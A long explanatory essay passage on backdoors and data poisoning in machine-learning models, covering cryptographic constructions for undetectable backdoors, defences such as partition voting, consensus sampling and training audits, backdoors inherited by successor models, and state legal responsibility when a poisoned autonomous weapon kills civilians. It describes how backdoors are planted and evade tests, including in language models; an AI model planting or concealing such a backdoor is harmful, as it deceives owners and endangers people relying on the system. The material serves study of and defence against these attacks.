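*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors will get past any practical test. Its example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by slightly changing it, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, and it can sell that service to applicants.

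One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker alongside the loan model, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the answer instead of the model. The bank could query the system for years without finding an input on which it differs from the same model without the checker. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them. However, the construction does not hide the checker from someone who reads the weights.

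Another construction survives even that inspection. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ keep their initial random values. The saboteur draws those values from a distribution with a hidden direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the decision. Telling these values from numbers drawn normally is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also rely on for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

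"Undetectable" has a precise meaning in this work. For any test that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time,

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) ≈ 0

The backdoor still exists, and someone with unlimited computing power could find it. Using it can also expose it. In the lattice construction, anyone who sees an input before and after the saboteur alters it can subtract one from the other to get the key.

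The proof also rules out a general certificate of robustness. Suppose a training method produced only models that small changes to the input could never fool. A saboteur could produce a model that looks the same but can be fooled by a small change to any input. A practical test that certified the robust model would also certify the sabotaged one.

Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it behaves exactly as before, but ordinary further training no longer changes its weights. An owner would probably notice that the model had stopped learning. It is not yet known whether the lattice backdoor can survive retraining without such an obvious sign.

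These results concern a saboteur, such as a supplier, who trains the model or at least controls its random numbers. Someone who only poisons data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such a saboteur would probably fail to make a backdoor undetectable in their sense.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice construction's backdoor is undetectable but gives the saboteur no special power, because someone without the key can fool the model at least as well. Their own construction does give the saboteur such power, and it works in deeper networks. It requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The saboteur generates this matrix together with a secret z, so that the inputs x and x + z give nearly the same output even though they are far apart.

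The saboteur's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), while a tester with unlimited computing power can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones only by a margin of about √(m/n). If the layer compresses its input a hundredfold, that margin is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With that margin, a tester given a model equally likely to be clean or backdoored would classify it correctly at most 55 per cent of the time. An exhaustive search could find two distant inputs with nearly the same output, but that would not prove sabotage, because honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too.

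Language models do not normally have a frozen random first layer. A 2024 construction covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call it far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) discusses another construction, which writes cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. Nobody can feasibly trigger that backdoor without the key, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the weights. The strongest proofs therefore do not yet apply to the language models people use.

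*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result that favours the owner when the saboteur can only poison data. It considers backdoors in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Training that installs the rule is also a way of learning it, so an owner with as many labelled examples as the saboteur used could run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers equally well. The saboteur therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the owner to learn this way.

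Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The saboteur's success and the owner's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the owner needs examples of triggered inputs, which an owner who has never seen the attack won't have. The proof also assumes that any polynomial-time computation is feasible, even repeating a very expensive training run. The proof does not cover poisoned inputs that the saboteur has tuned to the secret. The result is therefore most useful after an attack, when the owner has logs of triggered inputs and wants to block new ones.

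### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose that a program for adding numbers, which wrap round as on a clock, is wrong on a random 15 per cent of its inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program work out

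(x + u) + (y − u)

That takes three steps, each with a 15 per cent chance of error, so the answer is right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program is wrong about x + y itself, because the user never asks it to add those two numbers directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for an input x*, their procedure picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, runs the model on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median result. A saboteur who has rigged the model's answer for x* gains nothing, because the procedure almost never runs the model on x* itself.

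The price is a loss of precision. In the basic version, the guaranteed error is 20n times the original error, where n is the number of input variables. If a model with 1,000 variables is usually right to within one dollar, the guarantee is

20 × 1,000 × 1 dollar = 20,000 dollars

A refined version does better if the noise in the true data is harmless. Other versions cover polynomials, with larger losses of precision, and functions such as shallow decision trees.

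The method's security depends on an assumption about the task. It assumes nothing about the model except its accuracy, which the owner can check. This is a strength, because a saboteur can corrupt a model that estimates tax but cannot change how tax relates to income. The weakness is that nobody has found a suitable property for recognising tanks or writing text, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave the search for broader classes of task to future work. For the tasks where the method works best, the owner could often train a simple model themselves instead.

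The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggested averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input as a partial defence. This needs less knowledge of the task but protects only against small alterations. A saboteur who knows how far the copies will differ from the original can corrupt the model's answers throughout that range.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that needs no such assumption about the task. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups based only on the example's content. The owner trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every input.

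A poisoned example that a saboteur adds enters only one group, so it can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Apart from a small adjustment for ties,

number of added examples withstood = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

A lead of 100 votes therefore withstands about 50 poisoned examples. Withstanding 250, the number that produced gibberish in the pretraining experiments, takes a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

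Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image collections. The last column shows how many training examples can be added or removed with the answer still provably correct for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
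| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Each extra model leaves less data for the others. With 1,200 models, each one learns from about 50 digits, which is enough for a useful vote because digits are easy to recognise. On the harder collections, adding models made the votes so unreliable that the guarantee became weaker. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, there is little room for improvement, because voting with the most data-efficient models already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

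The guarantee is much stronger if the saboteur can change only labels. All the models can then learn from every picture without its label, and the owner divides only the labels among them. With 400 models, the traffic-sign system withstood 176 changed labels at 95.8 per cent accuracy. An army that takes its own photographs but pays strangers to label them could use this version.

The method is impractical for large language models. Dividing the original Apertus model's 15 trillion tokens among 500 models would leave each with 30 billion, and the owner would have to run all 500 for every answer. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, all 500 would have to agree, but two good answers to an open question rarely match word for word. Starting all 500 from the same pretrained model would save money, but poison in that model would affect every vote.

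The proved bound is probably too pessimistic about the gibberish attack, since it assumes that one document is enough to corrupt a model. If each model took 250, corrupting a majority of 500 would take

251 × 250 ≈ 63,000 documents

This estimate comes from one experiment and carries no guarantee.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, adapt the idea to models that generate text or images. The owner has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with probability

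(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) ÷ (average of all k probabilities)

If the procedure rejects an answer, it tries again, up to R times, and then declines to answer. Suppose that two of three models are safe and give a harmful command a probability of one in a million, while a backdoored third gives it 90 per cent. Each time the procedure draws that command, it has only about a one in 300,000 chance of accepting it.

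In general, the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. To get round this limit, a saboteur would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, or two of the three in this example. Kalai and colleagues tried the procedure on 30 image prompts, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in its pictures. The procedure released none of the pictures with the hidden number. It declined 37 per cent of the prompts when allowed one try and none when allowed four.

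The method is harder to apply to text. Even safe language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the method would often decline to answer. It should work better for yes-or-no questions and other tightly constrained answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by trying to identify and exclude unsafe models. Neither version can help if most of the models share a backdoor, for instance because their developers trained on the same poisoned web pages.

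### What a record of training proves

A customer may also want proof that a model was trained on the data its supplier declared. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks for an auditor who suspects that the developer is lying. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole training run would be too expensive, so the auditor looks for signs that the record is genuine.

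One sign is that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen:

memorisation of an example = average loss on unseen examples − loss on that example

In a genuine record, this figure usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example, but checkpoints a developer has made up lack the jump.

The developer must also compute a seed from digests of all the training data and use it to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of the data changes both. A developer who has secretly trained on one dataset therefore cannot feasibly find another that would have led to the same weights. The seed should also stop a saboteur who tampers only with the random numbers. The 2022 work on undetectable backdoors showed that even a proof of correct training is not enough if it leaves those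 numbers unchecked.

If part of the record looks suspicious, the auditor can repeat that part of the training. The team tried these checks on a language model with 124 million parameters. Apart from any retraining, the new checks took about 1.3 per cent of the computing used to train the model. Retraining exposed additions equal to 5 per cent of one segment's data when they came from a different source. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so the smallest addition tested was

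0.05 × 490,000,000 ≈ 25 million tokens

This is nearly 60 times the 420,000 tokens of poison in the gibberish experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small edits to the weights or small additions that plant a backdoor. It also does not cover reinforcement learning. They describe the checks as a starting point and do not claim to have proved them secure.

A perfect record would still not show that the data were clean, because a developer can unknowingly train on poisoned web pages and accurately record doing so. If someone later identifies the poisoned pages, the owner can use the record to check whether the model trained on them, which the owner might otherwise have to guess.

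### Models that help to train their successors

In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that leaves no trace in source code. It sits in the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. Thompson's altered compiler added a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program. Whenever it compiled a new compiler, it inserted the code that makes both of these changes. Programmers could inspect every line of the compiler's source and find nothing, but the old compiler would still put the backdoor into each new one.

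The standard reply is diverse double-compiling, a method the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed in detail. The owner uses a second, independent compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code, then uses the result to build the same source again. This final version should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, and if it doesn't, something is wrong. The method works unless both compilers contain the same backdoor.

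*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends this method for AI software, along with build procedures that produce an identical file every time. Both are needed because corrupted build software can put a backdoor into a network whose design is clean.

Thompson's argument also applies to models that help to train their successors, since a corrupted one can pass on its backdoor through harmless-looking examples, as in the experiments with lists of numbers. The inheritance is less reliable than in Thompson's compiler, which copied its alterations exactly every time. If a backdoor had a 70 per cent chance of surviving each generation, its chance of surviving five would be

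0.7⁵ ≈ 17 per cent

A saboteur could try to train a model to preserve its own backdoor, but that behaviour is much more complicated than any planted in the poisoning experiments.

Wheeler's reply does not work as well for models. A developer could train the successor twice, with help from two unrelated models, and compare the results. But Choi and colleagues note that small hardware variations make even identical training runs end with different weights. Two different teachers would also produce different successors without any sabotage. The developer would have to compare behaviour instead, which is another test that may miss the trigger. Even so, comparing the successors' answers during use could give a warning, unless both teachers had learned from the same poisoned data.

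### Which saboteurs each assurance covers

No mathematical method stops an engineer from replacing a certified model with another after the audit. Preventing this requires controls on people and machines, such as limits on who can change the data and weights, approval of each change by a second person, and secure records of who made it. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require checks on the origin and integrity of data while developers are still building datasets and models. The memorandum's practical aim is to establish how far the data can be trusted and what to do when that trust fails.

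| Assurance | Outsider who poisons public data | Supplier who trains the model | Insider or intruder at the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests | Good against broad damage; weaker against rare triggers | Weak, and provably so for some simple networks | Weak if the saboteur knows the tests |
| Proved bound on poison | Strong up to the stated number of examples, mainly for classifiers | None unless the owner can verify how the supplier trained the models | None if the saboteur can alter the models or the vote |
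| Verifiable record of training | Identifies the data but does not show that they are clean | Can expose large undeclared changes; misses small ones | The same, if the auditor is independent |
| Control over people and machines | Little, because the data come from outside | Little, unless the customer can supervise the supplier | The best protection available, but with no measurable guarantee |

An owner needs to combine these assurances because each proof depends on conditions it cannot establish. The guarantee that a traffic-sign reader will withstand 20 poisoned examples holds only if its 50 models were trained on separate data. A training record can help show that they were, but the owner must also make sure nobody changes the models after the audit. For a large language model, even the combined assurances would be incomplete, because no practical method can prove that a few hundred poisoned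 documents have had no effect.

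## Who is responsible when a sabotaged weapon kills bystanders

A state can run every available check on a weapon's AI and still send a poisoned weapon to sea. If the weapon kills people from a third country, their government could blame the state that fired it, the state that corrupted it, or both. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has analyzed such a case.

State A has a fleet of underwater vehicles that fire missiles on their own when they perceive an attack on A or the imminent threat of one. State B poisons their training data so that they will see threats that do not exist. B knows that they may fire at harmless objects, although it does not necessarily want that. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack. The ship sails under the flag of State C, a neighbouring country. The vehicles fire at the ship and at a naval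 operations centre on C's territory.

Two bodies of law apply. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force, and allows it mainly in self-defence. Humanitarian law governs how a state fights. A state that violates either must repair the harm it causes, and the injured state may take countermeasures, which are peaceful acts that would normally be unlawful. Deeks considers only the responsibility of states, not the criminal guilt of individuals.

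Both A and B helped to cause the deaths. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that lawyers separate two kinds of causation. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the act. Legal causation means that the connection is direct, foreseeable and important enough to justify holding someone responsible. The vehicles would not have fired without B's poison, and B would have had nothing to poison if A had not built them. The dispute is therefore about legal causation, and the law allows more than one state to be responsible for the same deaths.

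### What the owner had to do

A's responsibility depends on how much care the law requires of a state. On the strictest reading of the Charter, a state may defend itself only if an attack really has happened, so A is responsible for an honest mistake whatever precautions it took. Deeks thinks states would more readily accept a duty to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. After an American warship shot down a civilian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a mistaken act of self-defence need not break the law, and several other states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. Humanitarian law has a similar test, based on what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

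A reasonable state in A's position would train the vehicles on enough good data, test them thoroughly, protect them from hackers and perhaps fit a mechanism that disables them if someone interferes. It would also carry out a weapons review, the legal check on new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. Of these measures, protection from hackers has the least settled legal basis. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise about missiles that an enemy hacks in flight, finds no explicit state practice on this, but argues that the duty to take feasible precautions could include it.

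Much then depends on when B interfered. If B poisoned the data before the weapons review, Deeks thinks A is probably responsible, assuming a reasonable state would have kept the poison out and run tests that exposed it. The assumption about tests is fair for clumsy sabotage, because trials will probably expose vehicles that detect threats everywhere. But even excellent tests can miss a backdoor, so A's failure to find one would be weak evidence that A was careless.

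In the other version of the case, B breaks into the vehicles after the tests and changes the model. If A had reasonable security, it could argue that it did all the law required. It could also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible or unforeseen event outside its control makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. A standard example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or it had accepted the risk.

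Deeks thinks lawyers could disagree about whether force majeure applies here, since A took precautions but also chose to rely on autonomous weapons that someone might sabotage. The case against the excuse seems stronger, because a senior US Army official warned publicly about poisoned training data in 2024, so a navy can hardly call it unforeseen. Deeks similarly argues that a clash between two autonomous fleets that misread each other's signals might have counted as force majeure in 2015 but is now easy to foresee.

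A might also claim that B coerced it, because a state that coerces another into an unlawful act is responsible for that act if it knows the circumstances. But coercion normally means putting pressure on a government that then gives in, and A's government did not know anything was happening. Deeks thinks it more accurate to say that B hijacked the vehicles.

Deeks would like states to go further and adopt an "abundance of caution" standard for any AI that can start a fight. States would need very high confidence in the system. Before using it, they would pay friendly hackers to attack it and would test it against another side's autonomous systems. Under this standard, A would probably be responsible even if B broke in after the tests, unless A's security was very strong and nobody could reasonably have expected B to have the skill. Some lawyers think that even a valid excuse does not remove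 a state's duty to pay compensation.

Kwik also argues that owners such as A must keep checking their systems but are answerable only for sabotage they could have foreseen and identified. A state that recklessly approves a model trained on unsafe data is in a worse legal position than one that took every reasonable step but was sabotaged by a very sophisticated opponent.

Warning signs at sea would change this. In *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber* (Articles of War, 2025), the US Army lawyer Emily Bobenrieth reports that a panel of experts thought commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways, and decide at once whether they can still lawfully use it. If a commander had seen the vehicles track ferries as if they were warships but left them armed, the sabotage would be a poor defence for either the commander or A.

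### What the saboteur did wrong

Few lawyers would call poisoning a dataset a use of force in itself. Deeks thinks the case against B is stronger if B could foresee that the vehicles might launch missiles, because B would then have caused an unlawful use of force against C. If B could not foresee this, it seems only to have broken the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, which is a less serious wrong and one committed against A. C, whose passengers and sailors were under fire, would have no claim against B on that ground.

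Deeks settles the matter in advance by assuming that B knew what might happen. If B had expected only that the vehicles would respond too slowly to B's ships, the legal answer could change even if the same cruise ship were hit.

Under humanitarian law, a state may sabotage an enemy's weapons, but it must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Deeks therefore asks whether B took reasonable steps to make sure the poisoned vehicles would still comply with those rules. B took none, so it arguably wronged C by enabling an indiscriminate strike that killed civilians. B could have limited the danger, for example by only adding situations in which the vehicles hold fire.

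Because A's vehicles fired, the saboteur may count only as "enabling" the attack, and someone who enables an attack has much less strict duties than an attacker.

### When a saboteur takes on an attacker's duties

Kwik proposes that those stricter duties pass to the saboteur if the saboteur intends violent harm or could reasonably foresee it. The harm may be to the owner's forces or to civilians, and the saboteur need not know how much will fall on each. The table applies this test to the five military aims of sabotage, with examples from the underwater vehicles.

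| What B wants the vehicles to do | Is the sabotage itself an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| Sink A's own warships | Yes, because violence is the purpose |
| Sink cruise ships, to turn C against A | Yes, and an unlawful one, because the purpose is to hit civilians |
| Waste missiles on anything except B's fleet | Yes, if B can reasonably foresee that the missiles will do harm |
| Overlook B's submarines | Usually no, though some lawyers might say yes if it seriously weakened A's forces |
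| Make more mistakes of any kind | Yes, if B can reasonably foresee that the mistakes will do harm |

If B is the attacker, it must fully comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. If it used a backdoor, for instance, B could reduce the harm by showing the trigger only when few civilians were nearby. If B foresaw excessive civilian harm and went ahead anyway, the people responsible might be guilty of a war crime.

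Making a weapon overlook one's own forces is usually lawful, for the same reason camouflage is. Kwik sees a possible exception if the weapon holds fire because it labels the saboteur's soldiers as Red Cross staff. Pretending to have protected status can be perfidy, a forbidden kind of deception. Kwik tends to think that only a human being can be deceived in the required sense, and that a machine is just running its program. This view is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. If armies respond to such tricks by setting their weapons to ignore the red cross emblem, real medics will suffer, whether the trick worked on a person or a machine.

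Harm is much harder to foresee when a sabotaged weapon won't be used until later. Kwik imagines a saboteur who poisons a weapon so that it opens fire too readily, but the owner won't use it until next month and will decide where. Any harm is too abstract to foresee at the time of the sabotage, because it depends on the owner's decisions and on conditions nobody knows yet. Kwik thinks it unreasonable to expect the saboteur to calculate proportionality for a use that may never happen. The delay also gives the owner a chance to find the fault.

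A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack because the saboteur can control when and where the weapon goes wrong. Someone who activates a gun turret's backdoor by showing it a trigger can check for civilians first. But if an ordinary circumstance sets off the backdoor, the saboteur has no more control over the timing than someone who has merely made the weapon less accurate, and the law should treat the two cases alike.

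The underwater vehicles fall between these examples. B poisoned the data long before the shooting, and A chose where to send the vehicles, so Kwik's general remarks about poisoning count against treating B as an attacker. But Kwik also describes a weapon that guards convoys against ambushes. A saboteur who makes it less accurate in towns can expect it to shoot civilians, because the weapon's purpose is known and civilians live in towns. Similarly, A's vehicles are built to fire missiles at ships, and other countries' ships pass along most coasts. B could foresee, without knowing when or where, that vehicles that detect threats that aren't there might hit one of those ships. On balance, B is probably an attacker under Kwik's test.

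### The Oslo Manual and the parry

Other authorities would hold B less responsible. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a statement of the law of armed conflict by a group of experts, says that anyone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. It says that people who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it are responsible for the consequences if they knowingly direct it at a target, or a type of target, of their choice, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that its strikes will become indiscriminate, the manual says they have probably broken more general duties of care. Kwik takes this to mean that the owner keeps the duties of an attacker.

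B falls into the last group, because it knew what might happen but did not clearly want it. So the Oslo Manual would leave A with the duties of an attacker, while Kwik would transfer them to B. Kwik argues on practical grounds that even the most careful owner often cannot see that someone has corrupted its weapon, and that nobody protects the civilians if the duties stay with a party that cannot carry them out. This is a good argument for giving duties to B but a weaker one for relieving A, and Kwik does not relieve A, which must still monitor its weapons.

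William Boothby, a retired legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, distinguishes an attack from a "parry", in which a defender turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. In his view, someone who parries a missile is not using it as their own weapon and does not become the attacker. He keeps to this distinction in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). A defender who takes complete control of an incoming missile and uses it to do harm has probably become the attacker, he argues, but it is hard to call mere deflection an attack. He expects many cases in between to be difficult.

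The idea of a parry is fair to someone under fire. A ship's crew who jam an incoming missile have seconds to act, and they did not create the danger. But the idea does little to excuse B, because the underwater vehicles were not attacking anyone when B poisoned their data. B's sabotage created violence where there would otherwise have been none.

Some lawyers are also less permissive about parries than Boothby is. In one incident from the CCDCOE exercise, a state hacks an incoming missile to save its own civilians and diverts it into a neighbourhood in the enemy's country. CCDCOE considers this a new attack, whatever the motive, because the state knew or could clearly foresee the effects. Van Benthem likewise argues in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) that sending a missile back towards the enemy meets the definition of an attack.

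That definition raises a further problem for C because it refers to violence "against the adversary". CCDCOE concludes that a state which diverts a missile onto its own people has not made an attack, because they are not its adversary. C is not B's adversary either. If the same reasoning applied to neutral countries, B might escape an attacker's duties towards the people least involved in the conflict. One could answer that B aimed its sabotage at A, which is its adversary. Kwik counts foreseeable harm to civilians whichever country they belong to, which fits the purpose of the rules better. Boothby mentions a missile that a defender deflects onto a third country, and asks whether the defender, the state that fired it or both would have broken the Charter, but does not answer.

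### When nobody could foresee the harm

All these tests make the case against the saboteur weaker as the harm becomes harder to predict. That would be reasonable if unpredictable sabotage were also less dangerous, but it may be more so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan is a backdoor with a 90 per cent chance of killing five civilians at a known place and time. Another plan is to poison a widely used model, which adds a 1 per cent chance of killing one civilian on each of 1,000 separate occasions. The expected deaths are

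backdoor: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

poisoned model: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

If the occasions are independent, the chance that the poisoned model kills nobody is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The saboteur can be almost certain that someone will die, but cannot connect any death with a particular time or place. For that reason, the poisoned model may not count as an attack under Kwik's test, although the backdoor clearly does.

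Humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. But if an act counts as an attack only when its harmful effects are foreseeable, using a sufficiently unpredictable method is not an attack, and the prohibition does not apply. Kwik accepts in Articles of War that the test does not definitively settle who is mainly responsible when intruder drones disrupt a swarm in ways that neither side can predict.

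One approach is to ask only whether the saboteur could foresee the kind of harm. A pilot who bombs a city through cloud does not know who will die, but that is not an excuse. Several states, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, already count foreseeable indirect effects when they decide whether a cyber operation is an attack. By this test, the poisoned model in the example and B's sabotage are both clearly attacks. The test works less well when even the kind of harm is a surprise. Someone who planted insecure code in an enemy's software could honestly say they had not expected the model to give dangerous medical advice as well, at least until researchers published the effect in 2025.

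Lawyers could also rely on recklessness, which Kwik defines as suspecting that harm will very probably follow. For the CCDCOE, knowing that an act will have violent effects is clearly enough to make it an attack, but it leaves open whether recklessness or negligence is enough. A rule based on what the saboteur suspected rewards those who avoid finding out. Kwik's test is better because it depends on what was *reasonably* foreseeable, so a state would gain nothing by choosing not to study its own weapon. Research also raises the standard over time. A planner in 2026, for example, can read that the same poisoned examples produced a narrow backdoor in one model and a very broad one in another.

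Such a planner knows that the outcome is unpredictable, but it is unclear whether that counts as foreseeing harm. In a related case, CCDCOE holds that a state that hacks a missile in flight without being sure it can control it afterwards has endangered civilians, and cannot then claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Applied to poisoning, this principle would resolve most of the difficulty, because a saboteur's lack of control would be a reason to hold them responsible. But CCDCOE applies it to the human right to life, which a state owes mainly to people under its own jurisdiction, so passengers on a foreign ship far from B's territory would have trouble relying on it.

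Humanitarian law requires a state to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks, and the greater the risk to civilians, the more care it must take. Kwik accepts that poisoning a weapon for later use may break this rule even if the poisoning is not an attack, and CCDCOE thinks a state may break it by starting something whose harmful effects it cannot control. B could have shown care by testing its poison on a similar model, by staying away from data that civilian developers use, or by choosing a change that makes weapons hold fire.

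The rule is vague, however, and does not require B to weigh civilian harm against military gain. It also may not cover the people most likely to carry out the sabotage. CCDCOE's definition of military operations refers to the activities of armed forces, so an intelligence agency that poisons a dataset could argue that it is not conducting a military operation. Conti's proposal in Articles of War to poison Chinese and Russian military AI would have relied on the legal authority for covert action.

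Strict liability would remove the problem of foresight, because a state would have to pay for serious harm to civilians whatever it knew or intended. Deeks notes that scholars have proposed this for serious violations of humanitarian law, but that states have not adopted it. It could apply to A, B or both. If it applied to A, C could recover its losses quickly, since nobody doubts whose missiles hit the ship, and A could try to recover the money from B. But whenever A failed to prove what B had done, A would bear the cost, and B's sabotage would have hurt it financially as well as militarily. If strict liability applied to B, B would have a strong reason to avoid methods it cannot control, but C would still have to show that B was the saboteur.

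The duty of constant care is the only one of these replies that is clearly part of current wartime law. It is enough to show that B acted wrongly, but it gives C a weaker claim than a finding that B had attacked the ship.

### Sabotage before a war

Deeks does not say whether A and B were at war when B poisoned the data. If they were at peace, humanitarian law may not have applied to B. White argues in Articles of War that states usually poison data in peacetime, to prepare for a future conflict. Humanitarian law starts to apply when there is an armed conflict, and harm that appears during a later war does not bring the earlier act under it. In that case, the charge that B's sabotage was indiscriminate would fail, however careless B had been, but humanitarian law would still apply to A, which fired the missiles.

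Lawyers disagree about how serious this gap is. According to White, Bobenrieth concluded that data poisoning falls into a legal gap. Yet in Articles of War, Bobenrieth ends a report on the expert panel by saying that "the question is not where the law is lacking", but whether states will apply the law they have. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the panel discussed operations during armed conflict, where White also thinks the law works fairly well.

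Peacetime law contains some limits, but Corn and Jensen (2023) think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force. Their *"Attacking" Big Data* examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI. In a summary of the work, Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they note that many people have called Stuxnet a use of force but no state has formally done so. They also find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, much as there is none against espionage.

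The remaining rule, against intervention, prohibits a state from coercing another over matters that are the other state's own business. Corn and Jensen stress that the saboteur's intended result matters more than the act of corrupting data. If the saboteur wants to dictate the other state's choices, or to deprive it of something it has a right to control, the sabotage may be coercive. Deeks assumes more readily that B broke this rule. Deeks is probably right on the facts of this case, because deciding when to fire its own missiles is clearly a state's own business. Slowing a rival's research would be a less clear violation.

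Corn and Jensen conclude that "carefully crafted precision tools" could impede China's progress without breaking international law, though they do not recommend using them. Their legal reasoning is careful, but the conclusion depends on the technical assumption that the tools will be precise, which an outsider who poisons public data usually cannot check.

Some governments would prefer a simpler rule, under which any unauthorised access to their systems violates their sovereignty. Lawfare suggests that this rule will become more attractive as states come to see training data and model weights as national security assets, although it would also limit their own spying. The rule would apply if B broke into A's vehicles, but it would do little about poisoned pages on the open web, because publishing a page doesn't require unauthorised access to anyone's computer.

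White prefers to start with the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens introduced at the Hague peace conference of 1899. It provides that in cases no treaty covers, people remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers have never agreed on what this adds. Some think it has almost no content, while others think it can create obligations by itself. Most regard it as part of the law of armed conflict, in which case it does not apply in peacetime, like the rest of that law.

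White suggests in Articles of War that it could apply more widely, since its wording refers to cases not covered and does not mention war as such. The test would then be whether corrupting the data is compatible with basic humanitarian principles. White would consider whether harm was foreseeable, how essential the affected systems are to civilians, and whether anyone can reverse or control the effects. B does badly on the last point because it cannot withdraw the poisoned data once A has trained on it. Foreseeability still matters, but it no longer decides the question alone.

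White acknowledges that the clause gives no clear rules and does nothing about enforcement. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival would probably find a lawyer to say the clause did not apply. Its most realistic use may be inside governments, where a legal adviser could cite it as a reason to reject a plan that no treaty forbids.

### Proving who did it

C knows within hours where the missiles came from. To hold B responsible as well, C has to prove that someone corrupted the vehicles' model, that the corruption caused the vehicles to fire, and that the person who did it was acting for B. A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies and of people who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control, but not automatically for those of a patriotic hacker who lives there.

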